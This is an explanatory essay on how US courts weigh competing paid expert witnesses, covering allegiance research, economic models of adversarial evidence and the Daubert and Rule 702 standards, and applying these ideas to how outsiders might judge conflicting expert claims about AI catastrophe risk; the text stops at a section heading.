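# How courts weigh partisan expert witnesses, and what this offers for judging AI risk testimony

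## What expert witnesses do and why lay judges find them hard to assess

An expert witness is someone whom a court allows to give opinions, and not only to report facts, because of their specialised knowledge. An engineer, for example, may tell the court why a bridge fell. Courts have sought this kind of help for centuries. *Expert Evidence* (Saks 2023), a paper for American appellate judges, reports that a court summoned surgeons in 1345 to say whether a wound was fresh, and that the first expert to testify before a jury may have done so in 1620.

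In the United States, each side in a lawsuit usually chooses and pays its own experts. The fact-finder, the jury or lone judge who decides the disputed facts, then has to choose between them, but seldom has any training in the subject. Lawyers and judges have complained about this arrangement since at least the 1840s. Legislators, regulators and voters face the same difficulty whenever specialists disagree about something that matters, as they now do about claims that artificial intelligence may cause a catastrophe.

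### An expert's path through a civil case

Suppose a factory worker (the plaintiff) sues a chemical manufacturer (the defendant), claiming that its solvent damaged her nerves. The court must decide whether the solvent can cause that kind of damage and whether it did so in her case.

Her lawyers start by retaining a toxicologist for a fee. Saks points out that experts, unlike eyewitnesses, can be plentiful, so a lawyer who dislikes one expert's view may find another who disagrees. *Scientists as Experts Serving the Court* notes that a party does not have to call an expert whose opinion disappoints it. The toxicologist the jury hears may therefore be the first one the lawyers asked or the fourth. *Trials & tribulations* quotes the Supreme Court's remark in 1858 that opposite expert opinions "may be obtained in any amount".

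The toxicologist then writes and signs a report. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil suits in federal courts, requires her to state all her opinions and the facts or data behind them. She must also list her publications from the past ten years and the cases in which she testified as an expert in the past four, and say what she is being paid. A party that fails to disclose an opinion risks losing the right to present it, according to the law firm Brooks Kushman's *When Is a Full Expert Report Required?* (2026). Experts hired for the lawsuit must write a full report, but the doctor who was already treating the worker does not have to. The worker's lawyers must still disclose him, and the other side may question him before trial, according to guidance from the federal court for the Middle District of Florida.

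That questioning is called a deposition. The manufacturer's lawyers question the toxicologist under oath, usually with no judge present, while a court reporter records every word. The lawyers learn what she will say at trial and get a transcript they can confront her with if her testimony changes. The manufacturer has meanwhile hired its own toxicologist, who goes through the same steps.

Next the manufacturer may ask the judge to exclude the worker's expert. Courts generally admit any relevant evidence, but expert opinion must meet a higher standard under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Saks traces this standard to the old fears that parties can too easily select and influence experts and that lay people give experts too much weight. He also cites the legal scholars Frederick Schauer and Barbara Spellman, who question whether expert evidence really differs from other kinds and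 offer data in support. If the judge excludes her only expert on causation, the worker will often lose the case before a jury sits.

If the judge lets the toxicologist testify, the worker's lawyer questions her first. This direct testimony normally runs from her qualifications to her opinions and the reasons for them. The manufacturer's lawyer then cross-examines her, looking for gaps and mistakes. Once the worker's side has presented its whole case, the manufacturer calls its own toxicologist and the lawyers swap roles. Days may separate the two experts, and in an ordinary American trial neither gets to question the other. The lawyers then make their closing arguments, the judge explains the law, and the jurors deliberate in private. Their verdict usually gives no reasons, so nobody outside the jury room learns why they believed one toxicologist over the other, or whether they believed either.

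### Who loses a tie

The worker bears the burden of proof, so she has to persuade the fact-finder, while the manufacturer does not have to prove anything. The standard in most civil cases is a "preponderance of the evidence", which lawyers take to mean that her claim is more probable than not, but jurors may not understand it that way. In *Larson v. Jo Ann Cab Corp*, a federal appeals court explained "preponderance" as a Latinism for "weigh more" and doubted that most jurors clearly understand the phrase.

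In expert disputes, the burden of proof matters most when jurors find the experts equally believable. If they find the two toxicologists equally believable, they must find for the manufacturer and do not need to work out which expert is right. A court can therefore always reach a result, even when the people deciding the case are baffled, but in a case like this the result depends on who had the burden and is not evidence about solvents. If the law had put the burden on the manufacturer, the same jurors would have found for the worker on the same evidence.

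Some cases have no jury, because the parties do not want one or because the law gives no right to one. A single judge then decides both whether the experts may testify and how much to believe them. She must state her findings of fact, which gives an appeals court more to review than a bare verdict would.

Judges may not make decisions as much better than jurors' as people would expect. *Epistemic Exceptionalism* (2019), a law review article on how federal judges see their own abilities, finds the premise of their cognitive superiority exaggerated at best, though it grants that they are exceptional in intellect and professional achievement. Overconfidence matters in practice because a judge who does not notice that she needs independent technical advice will not seek it.

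### Hand's question and Brewer's answer

The best-known statement of the problem is "Historical and Practical Considerations Regarding Expert Testimony," which Learned Hand, then a lawyer and later a federal judge, published in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1901. Hand thought courts should use expert knowledge but questioned how they had come to do it. Earlier courts had sometimes picked jurors who knew the trade in question or called in skilled advisers whose opinions the court could accept or reject. Both practices had largely given way to calling experts as witnesses before a lay jury, which Hand considered an anomaly.

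Hand argued that jurors cannot judge between two experts who contradict each other, because each expert's statement rests on a kind of experience the jurors have never had. It is, he wrote, "just because they are incompetent for such a task that the expert is necessary". He concluded that only a tribunal whose members had the specialised experience themselves could be competent to decide.

*Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* applies the argument to judges as well as juries, both when judges try the facts alone and when they decide which experts a jury may hear. The essay quotes a federal appeals judge who in 1995 described himself and his colleagues as "largely untrained in science and certainly no match for any of the witnesses". Saks calls the usual reply, that jurors assess credibility all the time, "more of an illusion than a solution". A sincere expert can still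 be wrong. Saks mentions a Dr. Brown of Norwich, who may have been sincere when he told an English court in 1665 that the accused were witches and gave a scientific explanation of the fits in the case.

In *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process* (1998), the legal philosopher Scott Brewer made Hand's worry into a criticism of the legal system. He begins by imagining two groups of mathematicians who disagree about whether Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, with neither able to convince the other. A dozen people who are not mathematicians then hear from both groups and decide who is right. Few people would trust their decision, yet Brewer finds the way courts handle scientific disputes disturbingly close to this.

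He argues that a person must understand the aims and methods of science to choose non-arbitrarily between competing scientists. Most judges and jurors lack this understanding, so they rely on credentials, reputation and demeanour. He calls such choices "epistemically arbitrary" because the grounds for them do not justify believing the expert. A verdict that relies heavily on such a choice is also unjustified, both logically and legally. It fails legally because legal systems are committed to a norm he calls intellectual due process, which forbids deciding a person's case by arbitrary reasoning.

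On Brewer's view, a jury can reach the correct verdict and still have decided badly. If jurors side with the sounder toxicologist because of her manner, they are right only by luck, as if they had tossed a coin, and the losing party has a grievance even though the verdict is correct. The argument is strong if credentials and reputation are no better a guide to expertise than manner. That premise is most open to attack, because a doctorate in toxicology plainly has something to do with knowing toxicology. Brewer's argument is strongest in the ordinary contested case, where both experts have the doctorate and are separated by manner.

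### Goldman's five sources of evidence

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice in this position could choose between two experts without first becoming one. He accepted that the novice will usually lack the experts' reasons for their conclusions. But she may have grounds for thinking that one expert's reasons are better than the other's. He examined five possible sources of such grounds: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, third parties' appraisals of the two experts, evidence of their interests and biases, and their track records. Courts provide some evidence of each kind, though more of some kinds than others.

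Trials supply arguments above all. The jury hears each expert's reasoning on direct testimony, then hears it attacked in cross-examination and by the opposing expert. But much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which a novice cannot check. He thinks a novice can still learn something from how the experts answer each other. If one expert answers every point and the other leaves many unanswered, the first probably knows more, even if the novice cannot judge the answers. Goldman is wary of also trusting a quick, smooth delivery, because coaching can produce one. He repeats Brewer's warning that demeanour is a particularly bad guide where people pay well for it, as they do in adversarial legal systems.

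Agreement among other experts looks like a simple matter of counting heads. Goldman shows with a little probability theory why it is not. Let H be the disputed claim and let X and Y be two experts who both believe it. How far their agreement should move the novice depends on how much likelier it is if H is true than if H is false, and that ratio breaks into two parts:

[P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)]

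The second bracket is what Y adds. Suppose X would believe the claim 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 40 per cent of the time if it were false. The first bracket is then 2, and a novice who began at even odds should raise her probability for the claim to two in three. If Y is equally reliable and reached her view independently, the second bracket is also 2 and the novice should move to four in five. If Y merely follows X, the second bracket is 1 and the novice should stay at two in three. The same is true if Y sometimes disagrees with X but is as likely to agree with him when he is wrong as when he is right. More followers like this would add nothing, so a small group of independent experts can outweigh a large group of followers.

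Courts consider the views of other experts mostly when deciding whether to admit testimony. At that stage, judges may ask whether a method has passed peer review and gained general acceptance in its field. Jurors hear much less about the wider field. They typically see one or two experts a side, which makes the profession look evenly divided even when it isn't. A whole field can also agree and be wrong. Saks gives the example of arson investigators, who for decades relied on nearly two dozen supposed signs of a deliberately set fire, until tests showed that the signs could not be used to distinguish these fires from accidental ones.

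Jurors learn how third parties appraise an expert mainly through her credentials, which are the degrees, posts and publications that she lists in her report and that her lawyer asks about at the start of direct testimony. Goldman treats credentials as a kind of agreement too, since the people who award a degree certify that the holder has mastered what they regard as the methods and facts of the field. Credentials therefore have the same weakness as agreement, because a degree from a field with bad methods certifies a command of bad methods. A judge can also appoint a neutral expert, which would give the jury an appraisal from someone neither side hired.

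Goldman thinks an expert's interests and biases are among the easier things for a novice to find out about. He cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. In court, the expert's written report discloses their pay and recent cases, and the cross-examining lawyer can put both before the jury. This helps when only one expert has a stake. In the solvent case both toxicologists are earning fees, so comparing their interests may not help the jury choose between them. A bias shared by an entire discipline is harder for an outsider to spot, because the people she would ask about it have the same bias.

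That leaves track records, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best evidence. In his example, only an astronomer can predict that an eclipse will darken Santa Fe on a given afternoon in the next century, but anyone there that afternoon can see whether it does. A novice can therefore tell, without learning any astronomy, that someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something. Novices can check a car repair the same way, by seeing whether the car starts.

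Courts do worst on this point because, as Goldman remarks, a juror cannot look up how often each expert has been right. The toxicologist's report lists the past cases in which she testified but not whether she was correct, which in many cases nobody ever learned. No later event will show what damaged one worker's nerves, as watching the sky in Santa Fe shows whether an eclipse prediction was right. Goldman called his own conclusion "decidedly mixed", and for jurors it is probably toward the pessimistic end of mixed, since they have the most access to the kind of evidence that is hardest for them to judge and the least to the kind he rated highest.

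People who must judge claims that AI systems may cause mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control are in much the same position as those jurors. A federal court faced such claims in 2026 in Musk v. Altman, but most of those who have to weigh them are legislators, officials and voters. Even the leading experts disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could end in human extinction, and LeCun has dismissed the idea, so an outsider cannot choose between them on credentials. Looking at interests doesn't settle the matter either, because many people who play down the danger own shares in AI companies or work for them, many who stress it have built reputations, posts or organisations on the warning, and some people have stakes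 of both kinds. Track records help less than they would with eclipses, because everyone can check a prediction of extinction only when it is too late to act on it, and a prediction that no catastrophe will ever happen can never be confirmed. An outsider who wants a record to go by therefore has to look at what each expert forecast about smaller and nearer events.

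## How choosing and paying an expert changes the evidence

The toxicologist in the solvent case could have formed a partisan opinion in two ways. She may already have believed that the solvent damages nerves, and the worker's lawyers picked her for that reason. This is a selection effect, in which each side presents only experts whose views already suit it. Or she may have had no firm view when the lawyers contacted her and come to share theirs while working on the case, which psychologists call adversarial allegiance. A jury could not tell from her testimony which had happened, and she might not know herself.

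Training or ethical rules might reduce experts' allegiance to the side that hires them, but they would not stop lawyers from choosing experts who sincerely hold views that help their case.

### Two witnesses out of twenty

Suppose twenty toxicologists have each estimated how much damage the solvent does, and their estimates follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), with about two-thirds of estimates within one standard deviation of the average. The worker's lawyers call the toxicologist with the highest estimate, and the manufacturer calls the one with the lowest. On average, the highest of twenty estimates is 1.87 standard deviations above the centre and the lowest is equally far below it, so the jury hears two opinions about 3.7 standard deviations apart. Two toxicologists chosen at random would differ by about 1.1 standard deviations on average. The jury therefore sees more than three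 times the typical disagreement, even though none of the twenty has slanted their opinion.

A jury that knew how the lawyers had chosen could take the midpoint between the two experts' estimates, provided that opinion in the profession is symmetrical and both sides search equally hard. That midpoint is on average the true centre of the profession, and with twenty experts it is about as precise as the average of seven chosen at random. If the worker can afford to consult only five toxicologists while the manufacturer consults twenty, the highest estimate she finds will on average lie about 1.16 standard deviations above the centre. The midpoint then shifts by about a third of a standard deviation in the manufacturer's favour. Jurors seldom learn how many experts each side consulted, so they usually can't correct for this.

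Selection does more damage when the question has a yes-or-no answer. In one hypothetical profession, 95 per cent of experts think the solvent is harmless and 5 per cent think it is harmful. In another, experts split 50 to 50. If the worker's lawyers approach experts at random, they need on average two attempts to find a supporter in the divided profession and 20 in the nearly unanimous one. In the nearly unanimous profession, they have a 64 per cent chance of finding a supporter within 20 attempts and a 90 per cent chance within 45. Once they find one, the jury in either case sees one expert who says yes and one who says no.

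A party with enough money will find a supporting expert whether its claim is true or false. Goldman's ratio for the bare fact that it found one is therefore close to 1, and a juror should give that fact little weight. The expert's reasons may still deserve weight.

Experts also decide for themselves which side they will work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 American forensic psychologists whether they would evaluate a defendant in a death-penalty case for the prosecution, the defence or the court. Of these, 140 would work for any of the three and 42 for none. Another 18 would work for the defence, or for the defence and the court, but not for the prosecution, and 6 would work only for the court. Nobody would work for the prosecution but not the defence. On a nine-point scale of support for the death penalty,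 the 18 averaged 2.0, while those who would work for anyone averaged 3.3. A defence lawyer can therefore recruit strong opponents of execution who would turn down a prosecutor. This was a postal survey about willingness, so it doesn't show how much such attitudes affect an evaluation.

### The experiment with a false client

Real cases had already suggested that experts' findings vary with the side that hires them. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) describes a 2008 study of 23 Texas trials of sex offenders. Experts for the state gave higher scores than defence experts on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), a widely used measure of psychopathic traits. The two sides' average scores were slightly more than one standard deviation apart (d = 1.03). In *Flawed science?* (2020), the forensic psychologist Karen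 Franklin reports that prosecution experts score about half of those they assess in the high-psychopathy range, while defence experts score fewer than one in ten that high.

Figures like these cannot separate the two causes, because prosecutors may hire harsh scorers. Daniel Murrie and Marcus Boccaccini argue in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (2014) that only a true experiment can settle the question. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), they had already worked with Guarnera and Rufino to run one, in which they paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same case files and deceived them about who was paying.

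Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes the researchers' method. They offered free training on two risk instruments to experts who would return later to score offenders' files for a fee. Of the 118 who signed up, 108 returned about three weeks after the training. Each then spent fifteen minutes with a retired lawyer, who told half of them he worked for the prosecution and the other half he worked for the defence. As a defence lawyer, he said that not every sex offender poses a high risk, according to Franklin, and as a prosecutor, he said that the offenders his unit brought to trial were more likely than others to reoffend. He also hinted at more paid work. The files came from real cases, with identifying details removed. Only four participants guessed the truth, and the researchers discarded their scores.

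Chance decided which experts worked for which side, so neither the lawyers' choices nor the experts' own preferences could explain a difference between the groups. On the three main cases, prosecution experts still scored offenders about three points higher on the PCL-R than defence experts did. The scale runs to 40, and 30 is the usual danger threshold. Short gives effect sizes of 0.55 to 0.85 for these comparisons. At 0.85, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no bias.

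The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial would, and compared their scores. Pacific Standard reports that the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29 per cent of the pairings. Ordinary scoring error should produce a gap that large in that direction in fewer than 3 per cent. In research settings, two raters scoring the same person on the PCL-R come within two points of each other 92 per cent of the time.

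The other instrument, the Static-99R, estimates the risk that a sex offender will reoffend. It showed less bias, with effect sizes from 0.14 to 0.42. Short says that none of these differences was statistically significant, while Franklin says that the difference was significant in one of the four cases. The disagreement matters little, because with roughly fifty experts on each side, an effect of 0.42 is close to the usual cut-off for significance.

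The contrast between the instruments probably comes from how much each leaves to judgement. Much of the Static-99R is scored from recorded facts, such as the offender's age and earlier convictions. A PCL-R scorer must decide whether a man is glib or superficially charming, and two honest scorers can disagree after reading the same file. Most expert opinions in court depend even more on judgement. A toxicologist has no scoring sheet for weighing an animal study against a small study of factory workers, so allegiance may affect such opinions more than it affected PCL-R scores. The researchers raise this concern in their report to the funder, reproduced on the grants database Grantome, but the experiment did not test it.

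Even a test with strict scoring rules lets experts choose how to present the result. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* reports a survey of 109 evaluators who assess sex offenders. Those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to prefer ways of reporting a score that conveyed the lowest possible risk. Two experts can therefore agree on the score and still give a jury opposite impressions.

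The 2013 experiment had no group working for a neutral court, so it cannot show whether prosecution experts scored too high, defence experts too low, or both. Both groups received the same fee, and each heard a talk slanted towards its side, so the results do not separate the effect of money from the effects of joining a team or hearing one version first. Not every expert favoured the side that hired them. In one case, prosecution experts' PCL-R scores ranged from about 12 to 35 and defence experts' from about 17 to 34. But the researchers point out that fifteen minutes with a lawyer is a weak influence compared with the weeks or months of contact in a real case.

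Selection alone may not explain why the effect was larger in the Texas trials than in the experiment, since experts in real trials also interview offenders and gather different information. If experts' opinions follow a bell curve, and each side consults two experts and calls the one it prefers, the two witnesses will on average stand about 1.1 standard deviations apart in the expected direction, more than the largest gap in the experiment. The real figure will be lower because lawyers can't perfectly predict what an expert will conclude, but a modest amount of shopping for experts could easily separate the witnesses as much as allegiance does.

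### Later studies and proposed causes

Later experiments have found allegiance less consistently, and more often in what experts emphasise than in what they conclude. Bradley McAuliff and Jeana Arter (2016) gave 100 specialists in witness suggestibility a police interview with a five-year-old girl, an alleged victim of abuse. The specialists believed that either the prosecution or the defence had retained them, and the interviewer's questions were either highly suggestive or much less so. The retaining side did not significantly change how the experts rated the child's accuracy or the quality of the interview. Experts on each side did plan to emphasise points that helped their client, but only when the interview was less suggestive. Palo Alto University's summary of the study, titled *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, reverses this last finding.

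Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, found much the same in Germany. Their 159 participants, more than half of them students, assessed an ambiguous allegation of child abuse for the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. Ratings of the allegation's credibility did not differ significantly between the groups. But when participants listed the evidence that had most influenced them, the defence group leaned further towards evidence against the allegation than the alleged victim's group did. That difference only just reached statistical significance (p = .047), and neither group differed significantly from the court group. The defence group also found the case easier than the court group did, perhaps because the defence participants had read a one-sided account of it.

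Laboratory experiments sometimes fail to produce allegiance to the retaining side. Otzipka and Volbert report that Sauerland and colleagues induced it with partisan letters from that side, but that Arbiyah and colleagues could not do so with the same materials. Together, the studies are good evidence that retention can bias experts, but they don't justify a juror in discounting every paid witness's testimony by a fixed amount.

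One proposed cause is that experts feel they are on a team. Another is confirmation bias, in which an expert looks for evidence that fits the lawyer's theory after hearing it. Some experts may also hesitate to disappoint a client who could hire them again. McAuliff and Arter add that flaws attract more attention than strengths, which may explain why experts on both sides of their study dwelt on weaknesses in the interview.

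Experts are bad at noticing their own allegiance. In follow-up surveys, participants in the 2013 experiment agreed that the problem existed but thought it was worst among the clinicians least like them. Public employees blamed private practitioners, according to Grantome, and older clinicians blamed younger ones. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* reports that evaluators name willpower and introspection as remedies for bias, but neither will help much if evaluators cannot see their own bias.

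Structured reminders have worked little better. In an experiment by Short, participants who read about an expert's duties to the court showed as much allegiance as those who did not, but with only 38 people the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Otzipka and Volbert had half their participants test rival explanations in a matrix, which made no significant difference either. Hiding the client's identity addresses the problem more directly, because an expert who doesn't know which side hired her can't drift towards it.

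Researchers can also have an allegiance to a theory or method when no lawyer is paying them. *Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?* (2008) compared studies of three tools that predict whether offenders will reoffend. The correlation between prediction and outcome averaged .37 in studies by the tools' developers and .28 in studies by independent researchers. The gap may reflect bias, but the developers may also have used their tools more skilfully.

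### When partisans can still bring out the truth

None of this proves that a contest between partisans must mislead. Economists have built models in which self-interested parties lead a decision-maker, sometimes even a naive one, to the right answer. Each model relies on assumptions that a courtroom may not satisfy.

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts assume that parties can hide facts but cannot lie about them. Suppose the manufacturer has run ten safety tests and can prove how many the solvent passed. If the solvent passed all ten, the manufacturer says so. A judge who understands this concludes from silence that the solvent passed nine at most. A manufacturer with nine passes then also gains by disclosing them, because otherwise the judge would suspect fewer. The same reasoning applies to eight, seven and so on, until silence can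 only mean that the solvent passed none. One biased party is therefore enough to inform this judge fully, provided she knows that it has the test results and which conclusion it wants her to reach.

A naive judge, who believes the evidence she is shown and draws no conclusion from what is missing, needs opposing parties. Suppose she is about to award damages. If the amount is less than the full facts would justify, the worker gains by revealing those facts, and if it is more, the manufacturer does. Only the correct award leaves neither side with a reason to reveal more. The argument assumes that each side knows the whole truth and can prove it, and that someone always gains from correcting an error.

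In such a world the profession that splits 95 to 5 would pose no problem, because the manufacturer would prove how many experts held each view. That can be difficult in a real trial. A judge may refuse to hear many witnesses repeat the same point, and a survey of the profession may also draw objections.

*Naive, Biased, yet Bayesian*, by Luke Froeb and Bruce Kobayashi (1996), drops the assumption that parties start out knowing everything. It treats evidence as something each side pays to produce, like the results of repeated coin tosses. In the model, each side reports only the results that favour it, and the jury ignores this selection.

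A simplified version, which leaves out luck in the individual tosses, shows the reasoning. Let p be the share of all possible tests that would favour the worker. She reports H favourable results and the manufacturer reports T results that favour it. The naive jury gives her the fraction H/(H + T) of the sum at stake, S. If every test costs c, then a favourable result costs her c/p on average, because she must pay for the useless tests too. The manufacturer's favourable results cost c/(1 − p) each. Both sides stop when one more favourable result would gain them only what it costs:

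S × T/(H + T)² = c/p for the worker

S × H/(H + T)² = c/(1 − p) for the manufacturer

Dividing the second equation by the first gives H/T = p/(1 − p), so the jury's fraction equals p, the correct answer. If 80 per cent of possible tests favour the worker, she pays 1.25c for each useful result and the manufacturer pays 5c, so she presents four times as many and the jury's fraction is 80 per cent.

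A jury that starts out leaning towards the worker still reaches the same result, as long as both sides find it worthwhile to present evidence, because she needs less evidence and buys less, which cancels the lean. Unequal costs do change the result. If each test costs her four times what it costs the manufacturer, the jury sees odds of 1 to 1 instead of 4 to 1 in her favour.

Hyun Song Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998) compares a procedure in which two opposing parties present evidence to an arbiter with one in which the arbiter investigates alone. Each party may or may not have found decisive evidence, and it can withhold evidence that hurts it. Shin found that the adversarial procedure does better even if the arbiter is on average as well informed as the parties, because the arbiter can place the burden of proof on the party more likely to have the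 evidence.

A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose the worker and the manufacturer are equally likely to be in the right. The manufacturer discovers the truth 80 per cent of the time and the worker 40 per cent, while an independent investigator would discover it 60 per cent of the time. When the investigator finds nothing he must guess, so he errs in 20 per cent of all cases. If the parties compete instead, and the arbiter rules against the manufacturer whenever both are silent, the worker wins every case she deserves to win. The manufacturer loses a case it deserves to win only when it fails to find its own evidence, so the overall error rate is 10 per cent. In this example, the advantage over the investigator depends entirely on how the arbiter interprets silence. If she tossed a coin, the error rate would return to 20 per cent, and if she ruled against the worker, it would rise to 30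 per cent.

In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole asked who would find the evidence. They considered a decision with two opposing causes, each of which may or may not have evidence behind it. The status quo changes only when there is evidence for one cause and not the other. Investigators' rewards depend on the decision because nobody can observe how hard they searched.

A neutral investigator who earns a bonus when his findings change the status quo may have no reason to look for evidence on both sides. If each search succeeds half the time, searching on one side gives him a 50 per cent chance of the bonus. Searching on both sides gives him the same chance of finding evidence for exactly one cause, and a second discovery would cancel the first. Two advocates who each earn a bonus only if their own cause prevails will both search if the bonus is large enough. An advocate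 who does nothing cannot win, while one who searches wins a quarter of the time even against an opponent who also searches. Advocates may hide what they find, but they also produce evidence that the neutral investigator would not have looked for.

### How far the models fit AI catastrophe claims

Disputes about AI catastrophe only partly meet the requirement that statements be verifiable. If a company says that its model refused to help design a weapon in a particular test, outsiders with access to the model can repeat the test. Nobody can check in the same way whether AI has a 10 per cent or a 0.1 per cent chance of causing human extinction this century, so an expert can state either number without fear that the other side can prove it wrong. Milgrom and Roberts's argument therefore applies much better to the experiments and records behind a forecast than to the forecast itself. The argument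 also assumes that somebody knows the answer, which may not be true for extinction.

Their naive judge also depends on someone always gaining from a correction. Developers and the people who warn about them oppose each other on regulation, but both may benefit when the public thinks AI systems are more capable than they are. This belief can attract customers and investors to developers and make the warnings sound more urgent. A legislator could therefore hear the same exaggeration from both sides.

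A developer also has resources that most of its critics lack. It can test unreleased models, read its own internal records and use far more computing power than they can afford. On Froeb and Kobayashi's reasoning, this can make weak evidence of safety look as plentiful as strong evidence of danger. Critics can have an advantage too, because anyone can look for an alarming answer from a public chatbot at almost no cost, while evidence that a system behaves safely under many conditions is expensive to gather. Froeb and Kobayashi also treat each result as independent and equal in weight, but a hundred examples of the same failure in the same chatbot are not a hundred independent findings.

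A developer's silence is the hardest part to interpret. Shin's reasoning suggests that a legislator should hold it against the developer, because the developer is more likely than outsiders to know of a dangerous test result. But the developer may have said nothing because it never ran the test, because publishing the details would help criminals, or because its lawyers advised against it. A legislator who treats every silence as an admission will therefore sometimes be wrong, but ignoring silence altogether would discard the information that makes Shin's procedure work. Silence would be easier to interpret if developers had to state which tests they had run, even if they could keep some results confidential.

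Competition can also miss questions that neither side wants to raise. Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates search for evidence because each has a cause that might win. People who want AI development to stop and people who want no restrictions may both prefer not to ask whether a particular safeguard would remove most of the danger at little cost. If nobody gains by investigating that question, no expert will testify about it, and the public can't infer anything about the answer from the lack of testimony.

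## How judges decide whether an expert may testify

For most of the twentieth century, federal judges who doubted an expert's method asked whether other specialists accepted it. Since 1993 they have had to assess its reliability themselves, though they usually have no more scientific training than the jurors. The resulting rules determine which experts a jury hears, and they were the background to the 2026 ruling on the computer scientist Stuart Russell in Musk v. Altman.

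### From Frye to Kumho Tire

The older test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923). James Frye, on trial for murder, wanted the jury to hear from a psychologist who had taken his blood pressure during questioning and believed the readings showed he was truthful. The court refused because the method was not "sufficiently established to have gained general acceptance in the particular field" (quoted in *Engilis v. Monsanto Company*, a federal appeals ruling; Christen, 2025). A judge can apply this test without understanding the method, since she only has to find out what specialists think of it. But the test excludes a sound new method until the field accepts it, and admits a bad one if its own practitioners trust it, as arson investigators trusted their signs of deliberate fires. New York and Illinois are among the states that still use versions of the test.

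The Supreme Court dropped *Frye*'s general acceptance test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two families blamed their children's limb defects on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The manufacturer's expert had reviewed more than thirty published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug caused birth defects. The families' eight experts relied on animal and test-tube experiments, the drug's chemical structure and an unpublished reanalysis of the human data. The lower courts excluded this testimony because its methods were not generally accepted. The Supreme Court held that Rule 702, in force since 1975, had displaced *Frye*, and that judges must themselves make sure scientific testimony is "not only relevant, but reliable".

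The Court suggested five factors, now called the Daubert factors. The first is testing, meaning whether an experiment or observation could prove the expert's claim wrong, and whether anyone has tried. An experiment could disprove a claim that the solvent damages rats' nerves at a certain dose, but not a claim that it causes damage no examination can detect. The second is peer review, which gives other specialists a chance to find flaws, although the Court accepted that some sound work is too new or too specialised for the journals. The third is the error rate, or how often a technique gives the wrong answer. A laboratory can measure this for handwriting examiners by giving them samples whose authors it knows. The fourth is whether there are controlling standards, which are rules for carrying out the technique, like the scoring rules of the Static-99R. The fifth is general acceptance, which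 had once been the whole test. None of the five is compulsory, and the Court gave them no weights. When the appeals court reconsidered the Bendectin case in 1995, it excluded the families' experts again.

In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court told judges to examine an expert's methods, not the conclusions. Its decision in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) made the two harder to separate. Robert Joiner, an electrician and a smoker with lung cancer, blamed chemicals in the transformers he repaired. His experts relied partly on experiments in which infant mice developed a different kind of tumour after being injected with massive doses. The Court held that a judge may exclude testimony if there is "simply too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered". It also told appeals courts to give trial judges the same latitude whether they admit or exclude an expert, so an appeals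 court may uphold two judges' opposite rulings on similar testimony.

*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) concerned an engineer who had examined a burst tyre by sight and touch and blamed a defect. The Court held that judges must screen every kind of expert, scientific or not, and may choose the factors that suit the field. It also required experts to be as rigorous in court as in their ordinary professional work.

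### What Rule 702 now requires

Rule 702 absorbed these decisions in 2000 and took its present form on 1 December 2023. A witness must first qualify as an expert through knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The party offering the witness must then show the judge that each of four things is more likely true than not:

- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the fact-finder understand the evidence or settle a disputed fact;
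- the testimony "is based on sufficient facts or data";
- it "is the product of reliable principles and methods";
- the opinion "reflects a reliable application" of those principles and methods to the case.

Officially, the 2023 amendment only clarified the law, and Moore (2025), in *EcoFactor, Inc. v. Google LLC*, states that it left the substance of the standard unchanged. The party offering an expert already had to prove reliability by a preponderance of the evidence. But *Daubert* mentioned that requirement only in a footnote, as the Federalist Society's *A Brief Guide to the 2023 Amendments* points out, and many judges had become less strict, leaving doubts about an expert's data or how she applied her method to the jury.

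Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the toxicologist had enough data, but can imagine a sensible juror deciding that she did. The rule bars her from testifying, although the looser practice would allow it. The drafting committee first proposed the wording "preponderance of the evidence". Most of the public comments opposed it, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘More Likely Than Not,’ New Rule 702 Nearing Approval*, and many commenters misunderstood the existing law. The committee switched to "more likely than not", which it considered the same in substance.

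The amendment also reworded the fourth condition, which had required the expert to have applied the method reliably. It now requires the opinion itself to stay within what the method can support. Forensic science was a large part of the reason. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, an insider's account, describes how Eric Lander, who co-chaired a presidential advisers' review of forensic evidence, asked whether the committee could "change a comma" in the rule as an excuse to attach a long note on reliability. The committee could not do that, but the note to the eventual amendment warns forensic experts against claiming certainty for methods that depend on judgement. A fingerprint examiner, for example, may have compared two prints competently and still have no basis for telling a jury that a mistake is impossible.

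### Rule 403 and second-hand evidence

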